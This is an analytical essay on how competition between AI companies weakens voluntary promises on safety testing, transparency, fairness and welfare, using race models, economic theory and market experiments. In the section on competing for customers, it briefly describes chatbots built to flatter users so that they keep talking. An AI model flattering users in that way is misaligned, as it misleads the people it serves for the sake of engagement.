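# How competitive pressure shapes which moral considerations survive in AI development

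## Which promises are at stake, and what counts as dropping one

Companies that develop artificial intelligence have publicly promised to test their models for danger, tell outsiders what they find, avoid treating groups of people unfairly, and protect the people their products affect. Most of these promises are voluntary. The companies compete with one another, and keeping a promise usually takes time or money that a rival without the promise saves. Whether competition weakens these promises, and which ones companies drop first, is a question for economics and psychology as much as for the study of AI companies.

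On 4 February 2025 Google withdrew its 2018 promise to "not pursue" AI for weapons, which Quartz reported had been part of its AI Principles. Google now offers "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" instead. In *Responsible AI*, the blog post announcing the change, Google pointed to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership".

A year later Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, held to a similar restriction by refusing to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In March 2026 the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down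 a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

It is more useful to study individual promises than whole firms, and it would be a mistake to sort the two firms into a careless one and a careful one. During its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic also dropped a pledge to pause development. Semafor relayed one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

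In this report, a *commitment* is a company's public statement that it will or will not do something for moral reasons, specific enough for an outsider to check, such as Google's old weapons pledge. A promise of "appropriate human oversight" barely qualifies. *Competitive pressure* is the loss a company expects, in customers, investment, staff, prestige or strategic position, if a rival moves faster or more cheaply.

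### Four families of commitment

The eight voluntary commitments that the White House secured from AI companies include examples of all four families, though in very uneven detail. Fifteen companies signed in 2023, and Apple signed the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores every signatory on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the text.

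*Safety testing* means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before or during its use, and acting on the result. The signatories promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model on purpose to find its faults. Both company staff and outsiders were to do this, covering risks such as biological weapons and hacking. Several developers of *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time, have since written a *safety framework*, a policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies had one when Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

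*Transparency* means telling outsiders how a company built, tested and used a model, and what went wrong. Under the White House text, companies report each model's capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations. They usually do this in a *system card* (or model card), a document published alongside the model.

*Fairness* means avoiding unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people. The White House text says little about it. The title of the seventh commitment commits companies only to studying the problem, through research "on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", and the sentence of detail beneath it mentions safety teams, privacy and children but not bias. Wang and colleagues took their indicators word for word from the text, so none of the four under that heading tests for fairness. A company could get full marks there without having examined its models for discrimination.

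*Welfare* is the wellbeing of those a company affects: its users, the workers who label and moderate its data, and possibly AI systems. The pledge to protect children is the clearest example in the White House text. No indicator covers the workers who label data or *model welfare*, meaning any interests AI systems may have.

### What companies compete for

The most familiar kind of competition is for customers, and customers don't all want the same thing. Anthropic's refusal lost it the Pentagon's business, and within hours OpenAI, its closest rival, announced a deal to supply models for classified military networks. Yet in the following days Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. Companies can also win customers in ways that harm them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026),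 a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant called competitive dynamics "a major factor" in chatbots that say whatever keeps a user talking. This is a single opinion, but the mechanism is easy to follow. A chatbot that flatters its users keeps them longer, so a company that won't flatter them loses users to rivals that will.

Competition for investment matters because frontier development needs enormous amounts of outside money. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raised a record $81 billion. A company that depends on such sums has to keep investors convinced that it will not fall behind.

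Staff are scarce too, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes the "ever-growing pay packages" that leading labs offer. Employees can also press a company to make promises. Google published its 2018 principles and left a Pentagon project on identifying targets after a backlash from its workers, according to AFP's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025). It is hard to say how far Google feared losing those workers to other employers and how far it just wanted the protest to end.

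Scientific priority, the credit for getting somewhere first, is a separate prize. Whoever comes second gets little of this credit, so even a short delay may forfeit most of it. In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI worries that the final stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

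States also compete, and Google invoked this rivalry in its blog post, where the sentence on global competition leads into the belief that democracies should lead in AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reasons similarly that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as Ortutay quotes him. A truce among American companies would not relieve this pressure.

In a *race to the bottom*, rivals lower a standard one after another because each would lose by being the only one to keep it. In a *race to the top*, they raise it one after another because customers, staff or the public reward whoever leads. Anthropic (2026) offers its own safety framework of September 2023 as an example of a race to the top. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had adopted broadly similar frameworks. This shows imitation, but not whether customers or staff rewarded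 anyone for it.

### Five ways a commitment weakens

The bluntest way is repeal, as with Google's weapons pledge.

A company can instead keep the promise but make it depend on what others do, through a *competitor clause*. OpenAI added one to its framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Stelling and colleagues found related provisions at Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The danger is that each company measures itself against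 the others, so one company's lower standard lowers the baseline for all of them. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that a fixed threshold puts a careful developer at a disadvantage when its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

Narrowing a promise's wording is less conspicuous than openly dropping it. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. Stelling and colleagues found that by August xAI had removed the testing commitment and said it "may notify" law enforcement. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by a number, such as AI research progressing at twice its 2020–2024 rate. The next version compares progress with "historical rates" instead.

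A company can also drop a promise without changing its wording, by withdrawing the staff or time needed to keep it. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people doing responsible AI work and finds that they often lack the training and organisational support to do it well. Such a shortage need not come from competition, since ordinary neglect would also produce it.

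Finally, a company may have the people and the budget and still not do what it said.

Starved and broken promises are the hardest to detect because their text doesn't change. When a company repeals a promise, adds a competitor clause or softens a verb, outsiders can compare the old and new versions, though they have to watch closely. *Silent Revision* (2026), a collection of every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, includes nine files whose text companies changed without a new identifier, keeping the same web address or version label. A missing sentence may also have moved to a companion document. But evidence of starvation or breach is in staff lists, calendars and test logs, which companies seldom publish. Organisational researchers call the gap between stated policy and daily practice *decoupling*. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) traces it partly to poorly defined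 and under-resourced roles, so it can happen without a decision by senior leaders.

An outsider can conclude little from the White House scores. On securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, the sixteen companies averaged 17%, and eleven scored zero. A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public documentation. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons for not disclosing how it protects its weights. Vague wording also protects companies, because no particular number of dismissals would clearly breach a promise of "empowering trust and safety teams".

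### Competition or something else

Even when an outsider has established that a promise weakened, competition is only one possible cause. Most of the others could also explain the change to Google's weapons pledge.

Google may have dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons because politics had changed. President Trump had just rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety (Fortune, 2025), and the new principles appeared weeks after Google's chief executive attended the inauguration (Dawn, *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes*, 2025). Or the company may have learned that the promise was badly designed. A year later, Google (2026) described the update as reflecting its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks". Or it may never have meant the promise. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) cites scholars who see some corporate ethics statements as "governance-lite",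 a substitute for real accountability. This last explanation is the weakest for Google, which gave up actual military work in 2018. The reasons for Anthropic's February 2026 revision are just as hard to separate. Its announcement lists ambiguous danger thresholds, an anti-regulatory climate and duties too hard to meet alone, while a statement relayed by Firstpost cites "heightened competition".

These causes can also work together. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites both competitive pressure and the revoked federal order as forces weakening the labs' voluntary commitments. A legal duty binds every rival, so no company falls behind by meeting it. Once the government lifts the duty, a company that still meets it takes on an expense its rivals can avoid, and competition pushes it to stop. To judge how much competition contributed, we can ask whether the company would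 have dropped the promise if all its rivals had been obliged to keep it. No one can run that experiment on Google, but four kinds of evidence approximate it.

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. If competition is the cause, a promise should weaken after a rival's launch or a lost contract, or just before a release that the promise would delay. If politics is the cause, several companies should change their promises at once after an election, whatever their market position. If a company changed its promise because it learned something, there should be a test or an incident it learned from. Google's timing fits politics better, because it had competed with ChatGPT for two years without changing its weapons pledge, then dropped the pledge within weeks of a change of government.

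A company's stated reason for changing a promise is weaker evidence of its motive than it seems. Blaming rivals comes close to the *replacement excuse*, "if I don't do it, someone else will", and claiming to have learned something also makes the company look good. A reason deserves more weight when it is awkward to give, and when the company gives it at the time of the change and sticks to it afterwards. Google's blog post announcing its change mentioned both a deeper understanding of AI's risks and global competition, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the xAI and Google DeepMind revisions.

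Comparison with firms under less pressure should be more informative, but the results so far conflict. If competition erodes promises, companies outside the leading group should have stronger ones. Stelling and colleagues found some evidence of this. On 16 of their 65 criteria the best text came from outside the five leading developers, and on risk governance the Emirati company G42 scored 38% against 12% for Google DeepMind. Yet Anthropic, which is under as much pressure as any company, scored highest at 49%, and Cohere, outside the five, scored lowest at 7%. In the White House scores, the six leading companies in the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. But all six had also signed in the first round, in July 2023, and Wang and colleagues found that earlier signatories tended to score higher, so the scores cannot separate the effect of competition from that of early commitment.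 Stelling and colleagues also caution that a firm under less pressure may publish ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

The last kind of evidence is whether a promise comes back when competitive pressure eases. If it does, that strongly suggests competition caused the company to drop it, since a company has no reason to restore a rule it had found to be badly designed. A promise that stays dropped is much weaker evidence against competition, because a company that has grown used to its freedom may keep it. This test is hard to apply to AI because the pressure has hardly eased. Yet *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 first OpenAI and then Anthropic delayed training new models on safety grounds, and that both acknowledged the competitive disadvantage. We would not expect these delays if restraint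 returned only when rivals slowed down.

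## What economic theory predicts about which promises go first

When OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training in the autumn of 2026, each gave its rivals time to catch up. Economists have been modelling this trade-off between safety and speed for more than a decade. The trade-off begins with an ordinary market failure, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes. Much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on third parties, so its developer may have too little reason to prevent it.

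### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

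A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI itself and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity*, or how much it minds a rival succeeding safely. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it: the chance that the leader's AI is safe, times the value of a rival's safe win. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. It then wins with an AI that is safe with probability *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ. The follower holds back only if

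*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead Δ is at least *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by holding back and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower would get 0.3 by holding back and 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

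The leader cuts its safety even though the follower never passes it. An outsider would see a company winning comfortably with poor precautions and might well blame carelessness. The formula also implies that a company can keep its promises when it is far ahead but not when it is just ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies a similar distinction to states, where a frontrunner may pause from a position of strength while a laggard is tempted to cut corners.

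Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, and so does giving them information about capabilities. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1. With two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 50% chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own, and 67% if every team knows them all. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. Information raises the risk because teams that know they are close also know that a small cut in safety will decide the race. If each team knows only its own capability, however, only the weak teams take large risks. When capability matters enough, extra teams then lower the danger by making a weak winner less likely.

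The result on information, which seems to count against transparency, assumes that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models races in which luck also affects who wins. In this model, races are usually safer when small leads matter less, and revealing capabilities makes rivals compete harder if they discover they are close but ease off if they discover they are far apart. AI development seems closer to this kind of race, since a company can gain from a new algorithm or more computing power as well as from skipping precautions.

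### What the newer models change

Armstrong's teams choose once, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) watch each other and adjust their speed continuously. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and if the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behavior that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace. In between, either pattern is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

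Pacing is easier to sustain when firms can see what their rivals are doing, because they can respond to one that speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models for a while, since a firm that cheats builds a larger lead before the others react. A company that stops disclosing what it has built may therefore weaken its rivals' safety promises as well as its own transparency.

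In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player has less reason to stay safe once its rival is unsafe. Against a safe rival, a safe player earns 59 points. It could earn 121.6 by switching to unsafe development, but with some probability it would lose everything. Staying safe has the higher expected score only if that probability is above about 51%. Against an unsafe rival, a safe player earns just 5.4 points, while an unsafe player earns 68 if it avoids losing everything. The probability of losing everything must then exceed 92% for safety to have the higher expected score. A player can therefore keep a promise while its rival is safe and break it once the rival is unsafe, even if its own scruples haven't changed.

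In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that split limited resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the larger the share each puts into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. A disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a more hopeful result from the same model, in which competitors should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly. This also gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

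It is less clear how much one firm's restraint achieves. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), rivals slow only partly when one lab slows down, so the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that binds every lab. Gan models three labs going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months when they race and would take 69 months under a common rule.

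Gan separates two reasons labs hurry. Each lab wants the prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger its speed adds. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize before removing the second reason closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. These figures illustrate a scenario and don't estimate real risks. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that labs would race at the assumed speed.

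The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before. Even if every lab had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule on speed. Companies could keep every promise to test and audit but still drop the one that would reduce the danger most, the promise to wait.

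### Effort goes where someone is measuring

Race models mostly treat safety as a single quantity. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) even fixes the rate at which both players learn about safety, so neither can choose to invest more in it. Such models can explain how much a company will cut, but not why it would cut a fairness audit before a safety test.

An older theory of pay better predicts which promises go first. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides effort among several tasks and an employer who sees only noisy signals of the results. A larger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more pieces of worse quality, or neglect the machines. Teachers paid by test scores may stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking so they can drill what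 the test covers. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, even gave students the answers.

The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding the tasks that compete with it for attention. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another.

The analogy to AI companies is fairly close. Everyone can see a launch date, a benchmark score or a download ranking. Almost nobody outside a company can tell a thorough search for dangerous abilities from a hasty one, and the working conditions of data labelers are even harder to see. An AI company can copy part of the remedy by giving safety work to a separate team whose pay doesn't depend on launches. But it can't ask its customers and investors to pay it a flat wage, so they still reward what they can measure, and stronger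 competition makes those rewards depend more on measured results.

The theory also predicts that companies will weaken the less visible parts of a promise first, because they have more reason to protect the parts outsiders can see. For example, a test may get shorter while its description in the safety framework stays the same.

### When owners can no longer afford their principles

*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) considers owners who sincerely want to behave well. It treats ethical conduct as a normal good, which people buy more of as they get richer. If one firm hires children and cuts its prices, its competitors' profits fall. Their owners still dislike child labour, but they have less money to spend on avoiding it, and in a harsh enough market they must hire children or close. Shleifer gives similar accounts of corruption, executive pay, manipulated earnings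 and the commercial ventures of universities, in which the conduct spreads without anyone becoming greedier.

His treatment of corruption helps explain why some broken promises stay hidden. When an official takes a bribe to lower a company's taxes, both sides gain and neither reports it. When an official demands a bribe for a permit the company was already entitled to, the company loses money and has a reason to complain. Similarly, when a user enjoys a chatbot's flattery and the company profits from it, both will keep quiet.

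Shleifer doubted that customers would reward good behaviour soon enough, since a shoemaker who refuses to hire children may go bankrupt before the public starts to care. Moral appeals work better on firms with *rents*, profits above what a fully competitive market would allow. Protesters could influence Nike because its brand earned it such profits. Shleifer was more optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct. But that would be little help if the AI race ends within a few years, as it may. A record stock market debut does not prove that an AI company has rents, because investors who paid for growth expect to see it.

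Shleifer noted that his argument was closely related to Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), which reached a happier conclusion from much the same mechanism. In Becker's model, a prejudiced employer will pay extra to avoid hiring certain people. If women do the same work as men for lower wages, an employer who insists on men has higher costs than one who doesn't. Competition then reduces the profits that covered this extra cost. Economists have tested this prediction by studying pay gaps in American banking after deregulation.

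Together, the two arguments suggest that competition stops owners from acting on preferences that cost them money, whether those preferences are good or bad. Its effect on fairness in AI then depends on who bears the harm from unfairness. A speech recogniser that misunderstands a large group of paying customers loses sales, so competition should push its maker to fix it. A hiring model that wrongly rejects applicants from a small group harms people who never bought it, and the employers who bought it may not notice. An audit to find these errors would then cost money without raising sales, so competition should discourage it.

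### The replacement excuse, and when competition is harmless

The replacement excuse, that a rival would do it anyway, is a respectable argument. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) lists its three premises. First, the seller has moral concerns but can't act on them without losing sales. Second, the seller judges its actions by their consequences. Third, buyers gain from the unethical version, or at least want it. They may want it because the harm falls on others, as when a dictator buys weapons. They may also want something that is bad for them, as with overprescribed opioids, or the seller may have misled them.

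The strength of the excuse depends on where the lost customers go. Suppose a company refuses to serve 100 customers, and 80 go to a rival that does the same harm per customer while the other 20 give up. The refusal prevents a fifth of the harm. If the rival does twice as much harm per customer, the refusal raises total harm from 100 units to 160. The excuse then becomes a reason to compete harder, and Dario Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not build AI first takes this form. The excuse is weak because it treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. If rivals would slow down in response, as in the Chicago model, it overstates how much harm would remain after a refusal. Economists have also tested in the laboratory how much the excuse changes people's behaviour.

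One might expect fiercer competition to make the excuse more tempting. Dewatripont and Tirole show that under three conditions it makes no difference at all. The company must care about consequences in proportion to how much it sells, the cost of behaving well must also grow in proportion to sales, and the company must be free to change its prices. It then chooses its level of ethical conduct *a* so that

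α*W*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + φ′(*a*).

The left side is the good that slightly better conduct does per unit sold, multiplied by α, the weight the owners give it. The right side contains the extra cost per unit and the amount by which buyers dislike the change. The strength of competition does not appear on either side.

To see why, suppose a safeguard costs a company $1 per user per month and annoys users as much as a $2 price rise would. The company can keep its users by cutting the price by $2, so the safeguard's total cost is $3 per user. If the owners value preventing the harm at $4 per user, they keep the safeguard, whether they have a thousand users or a million. Tougher competition makes users more willing to leave, but it also lowers the profit on each one, and these two effects on the company's incentive to drop the safeguard cancel exactly.

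The result fails when the company can't lower its price. This may matter a lot for AI, because many people use chatbots for free and a company can't easily charge less than nothing. It can win those users only by changing the product. More competition then leads to more flattery if users prefer a chatbot that flatters them, and to higher standards if they prefer a more ethical one. Anthropic gained downloads after refusing the Pentagon, which hints that some users do prefer the more ethical product.

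It also fails when a principled company can't cut its price further without making a loss. When companies compete intensely for buyers who prefer the unethical version, they all end up near the standard of the least ethical profit-seeking company. A single such company entering a market of non-profits is enough to cause this. Under extreme pressure the owners' ethics stop mattering, but Dewatripont and Tirole find that those of workers and investors still count. Workers who accept lower pay to work somewhere decent, and investors who accept lower returns, make good behaviour cheaper for every company, including the worst.

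Race models predict instead that competition erodes safety, because the companies in them are competing for something different. In an ordinary market, competition shrinks the profit from each customer, and with it the reward for cutting corners, but the prize for reaching artificial general intelligence first needn't shrink when more labs compete for it. We should therefore expect competition to do more damage to promises that delay a frontier model than to promises that slightly raise the cost of serving each user.

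### A worked example with four promises

This example uses an invented company and invented numbers. The company has one rival and has made four promises. Each promise costs money and delays the company's next model by a number of days. In return, buyers who can see the promise reward the company, staff are easier to hire and keep, and the company avoids an expected legal penalty (the fine times the chance of having to pay it). The company keeps a promise only if the benefits exceed the costs.

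Each day of delay costs $1 million while the rival keeps the same promise, because both launch later. The cost rises to $3 million a day once the rival has dropped the promise and can launch sooner. All figures except the days are in millions of dollars.

| Promise | Delay (days) | Money cost | Value to buyers | Value to staff | Expected legal penalty | Balance before rival drops it | Balance after |
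|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | 30 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 10 | +15 | −45 |
| Publish a system card | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | +10 | +6 |
| Audit the model for discrimination | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 8 | +4 | −6 |
| Fund counselling for data workers | 0 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −3 | −3 |

The safety test's benefits are 25 + 20 + 10 = 55. Its costs are 30 + 10 = 40 before the rival drops the test and 90 + 10 = 100 afterwards. The company keeps three of the four promises at first but ends up keeping only the system card.

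The company never keeps its promise of counselling for data workers, because few buyers can see the counselling and the law hardly requires it. This kind of competition from the rival doesn't explain why the counselling is missing. If the owners cared enough about the workers to value the counselling at $4 million, they would fund it before and after the rival's change, since it causes no delay. Shleifer's mechanism could still end the counselling later if falling profits made the owners less generous.

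Each of the other promises has a breaking point, the cost of a day's delay at which the company gives it up. This equals the sum of the three benefits minus the money cost, all divided by the days of delay. The breaking point is $1.5 million a day for the safety test, $1.8 million for the discrimination audit and $6 million for the system card. The safety test has by far the largest benefits in the table, but the company drops it before the audit because it takes so long. The gap is narrow, though. If the test took 20 days, its breaking point would be $2.25 million and the company would drop the audit first. If skipping the audit carried no expected legal penalty, the company would drop it even before the rival moved.

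The company can also shorten the safety test instead of keeping it in full or dropping it. If buyers, regulators and most staff can't tell a long test from a short one, a shorter test earns the same $55 million. At $3 million a day, any test under 15 days then pays for itself. The company can leave its safety framework unchanged and run less than half the testing. Shortening the test would save money even without a careless rival, but competition triples the savings from each day cut.

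If the rival dropped the full test, a legal penalty on this company alone would have to rise from $10 million to more than $55 million for the company to keep its own test. If a law made the rival test as well, the cost of delay would stay at $1 million a day, and the company would keep the test even if its own expected penalty were zero. The rival's penalty would still have to be large enough to make it comply.

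### The predicted order, and what it assumes

Theory predicts that voluntary promises to people who are neither customers nor staff will go first. Promises to data workers are the clearest case, followed by promises to groups that a model treats unfairly without its buyers noticing. Many of these promises will fail from neglect before any rival applies pressure. Long safety tests and pledges to pause should go next because they are the most sensitive to what rivals do. Companies will probably shorten the tests before they change their written commitments. Routine disclosure should last longer because it is quick and visible, although a company has reason to leave out findings that would put buyers off. Duties that the law enforces on every competitor should last longest.

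Much of this order depends on developers losing more by delaying once a rival stops waiting. If customers don't mind receiving a model a month later, or if a small lead brings no advantage, safety testing would be among the later promises to go. The order also depends on outsiders being unable to see how good a test is or how data workers are treated. An independent inspector with real access, or a scandal, could change that.

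The example treats the promises as separate, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to hold each other to a safe pace when capabilities are hidden. If companies stop disclosing what they have built, their safety promises may fail sooner than the table suggests.

Finally, the company in the example ignores the chance that its own model causes a disaster that ruins it. A company that thought this likely would have a selfish reason to keep testing after its rival had stopped. If OpenAI and Anthropic had come to fear disaster more than losing their lead, that could explain why both delayed training in 2026 even though delaying hurt them.

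## Experiments on moral behaviour under competition

Most of these economic models treat a company's moral concern as fixed and calculate how much of it the company can still act on under competition. But competition might also change the concern itself. People who would refuse a harmful deal on their own might accept it once they are bargaining or competing with others. Economists have tested this by letting people choose between money and preventing harm to someone else, sometimes alone and sometimes in a market. More recently, computer scientists have run related tests on AI models.

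### Money or a mouse

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, offered 787 people in Bonn money for letting a laboratory mouse die. The mice were surplus animals that a laboratory would otherwise have killed, and the researchers bought and looked after every mouse a participant saved. Before choosing, participants watched a video of mice suffocating in gas.

Some participants chose alone between €10 and the mouse's life. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. They bargained for ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round counted. A third group traded in a market with several buyers and sellers.

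Of those who chose alone, 46% took the €10. Among sellers, 72% in the pairs and 76% in the larger market were willing to accept €10 or less at least once. Prices for a mouse's life also fell steeply in the larger market. Whether people chose alone or traded made little difference for goods without moral significance, so the market did not make people accept less money for everything.

In the press release *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk suggested that traders in large markets use the replacement excuse, that someone else would have made the deal. This can't explain most of the rise in willingness to let a mouse die, because most of it had already happened when people traded in pairs. In a pair, either person could save the mouse by refusing, so neither could use that excuse.

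Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, objected that the experiment labelled its market and non-market conditions the wrong way round. Shoppers seldom haggle. They decide whether to pay extra for a fair-trade chocolate bar at a fixed price, much like the participants who chose alone between €10 and a mouse's life. On this reading, the individual choice was the market condition, and people behaved better in it than when they bargained.

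Breyer and Weimann also counted dead mice instead of the prices people would accept. The share of mice killed was almost the same when people chose alone (45.9%) as in the pairs (47.7%). Falk and Szech had argued that far fewer mice should have died in the pairs because two people had to agree. If each had a 45.9% chance of accepting €10, only 21% of pairs would make a deal. Breyer and Weimann replied that this figure is too low, since someone content with €6 can trade with someone who insists on €14. A second person with a veto should have saved some mice, but we can't tell how many without knowing every participant's lowest price.

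Their last and most serious objection is that the market condition changed several things at once, including how the price was set, how many people decided and how many times they decided. A deal made in pairs also had only a one in ten chance of counting, whereas the choice made alone always counted.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of market interaction from that of repetition. In Zurich, 404 students chose between up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves and a 60-franc donation that would pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some bargained over how to split the 20 francs, while others decided alone which splits they would accept. Within each group, some did this once and others ten times. The table gives the share willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

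| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Falk and Szech compared the top left cell with the bottom right one, and the gap between those cells here is close to the one they found. But most of the gap comes from repetition. With the number of rounds held constant, the market made no statistically significant difference.

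Part of the effect of repetition arises because both studies counted each person's least moral choice, and ten rounds give people more chances to lapse. If we use each person's median choice instead, the share after ten rounds falls to about 57% both with and without a market, still well above 41%. Among those who decided alone ten times, the people who never changed their price behaved just like those who decided once. Among the rest, 89% accepted 10 francs or less in their least moral round, but only 42% did in their most moral round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat one good decision as a licence for a worse one later.

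This may matter for AI companies, which decide at each launch whether to keep a promise to test. A company that tests properly nine times and skips the tenth test has broken its promise, even though it behaved well on average. If companies waver like these students, more frequent launches will lead to more broken promises even if competitive pressure does not increase.

### Buyers who pay to avoid harm

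In the mouse and leprosy experiments, every deal did harm, but real customers can often choose a less harmful product. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) studied this choice in a laboratory market, first in Switzerland and then in China. Sellers could make a cheap product that harmed a third party or a more expensive one that reduced the harm. Many Swiss buyers and sellers kept choosing the less harmful product, which sold at a higher price. In an interview with the University of Zurich, Bartling put its market share in Switzerland at nearly 50%.

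*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling and Weber, 2013), an earlier version of the work, reported that responsible behaviour generally persisted when more sellers competed and when buyers had less information. This fits Dewatripont and Tirole's result that tougher competition can leave ethical conduct unchanged when sellers can freely adjust their prices.

According to Bartling, Weber and Yao (2014), people showed less concern for others when buying in a market than when making a comparable choice outside it. The difference was much smaller in Switzerland than in China, where harmful products were also more common. Running the experiment in only one country could have led to quite a different conclusion about the effects of markets.

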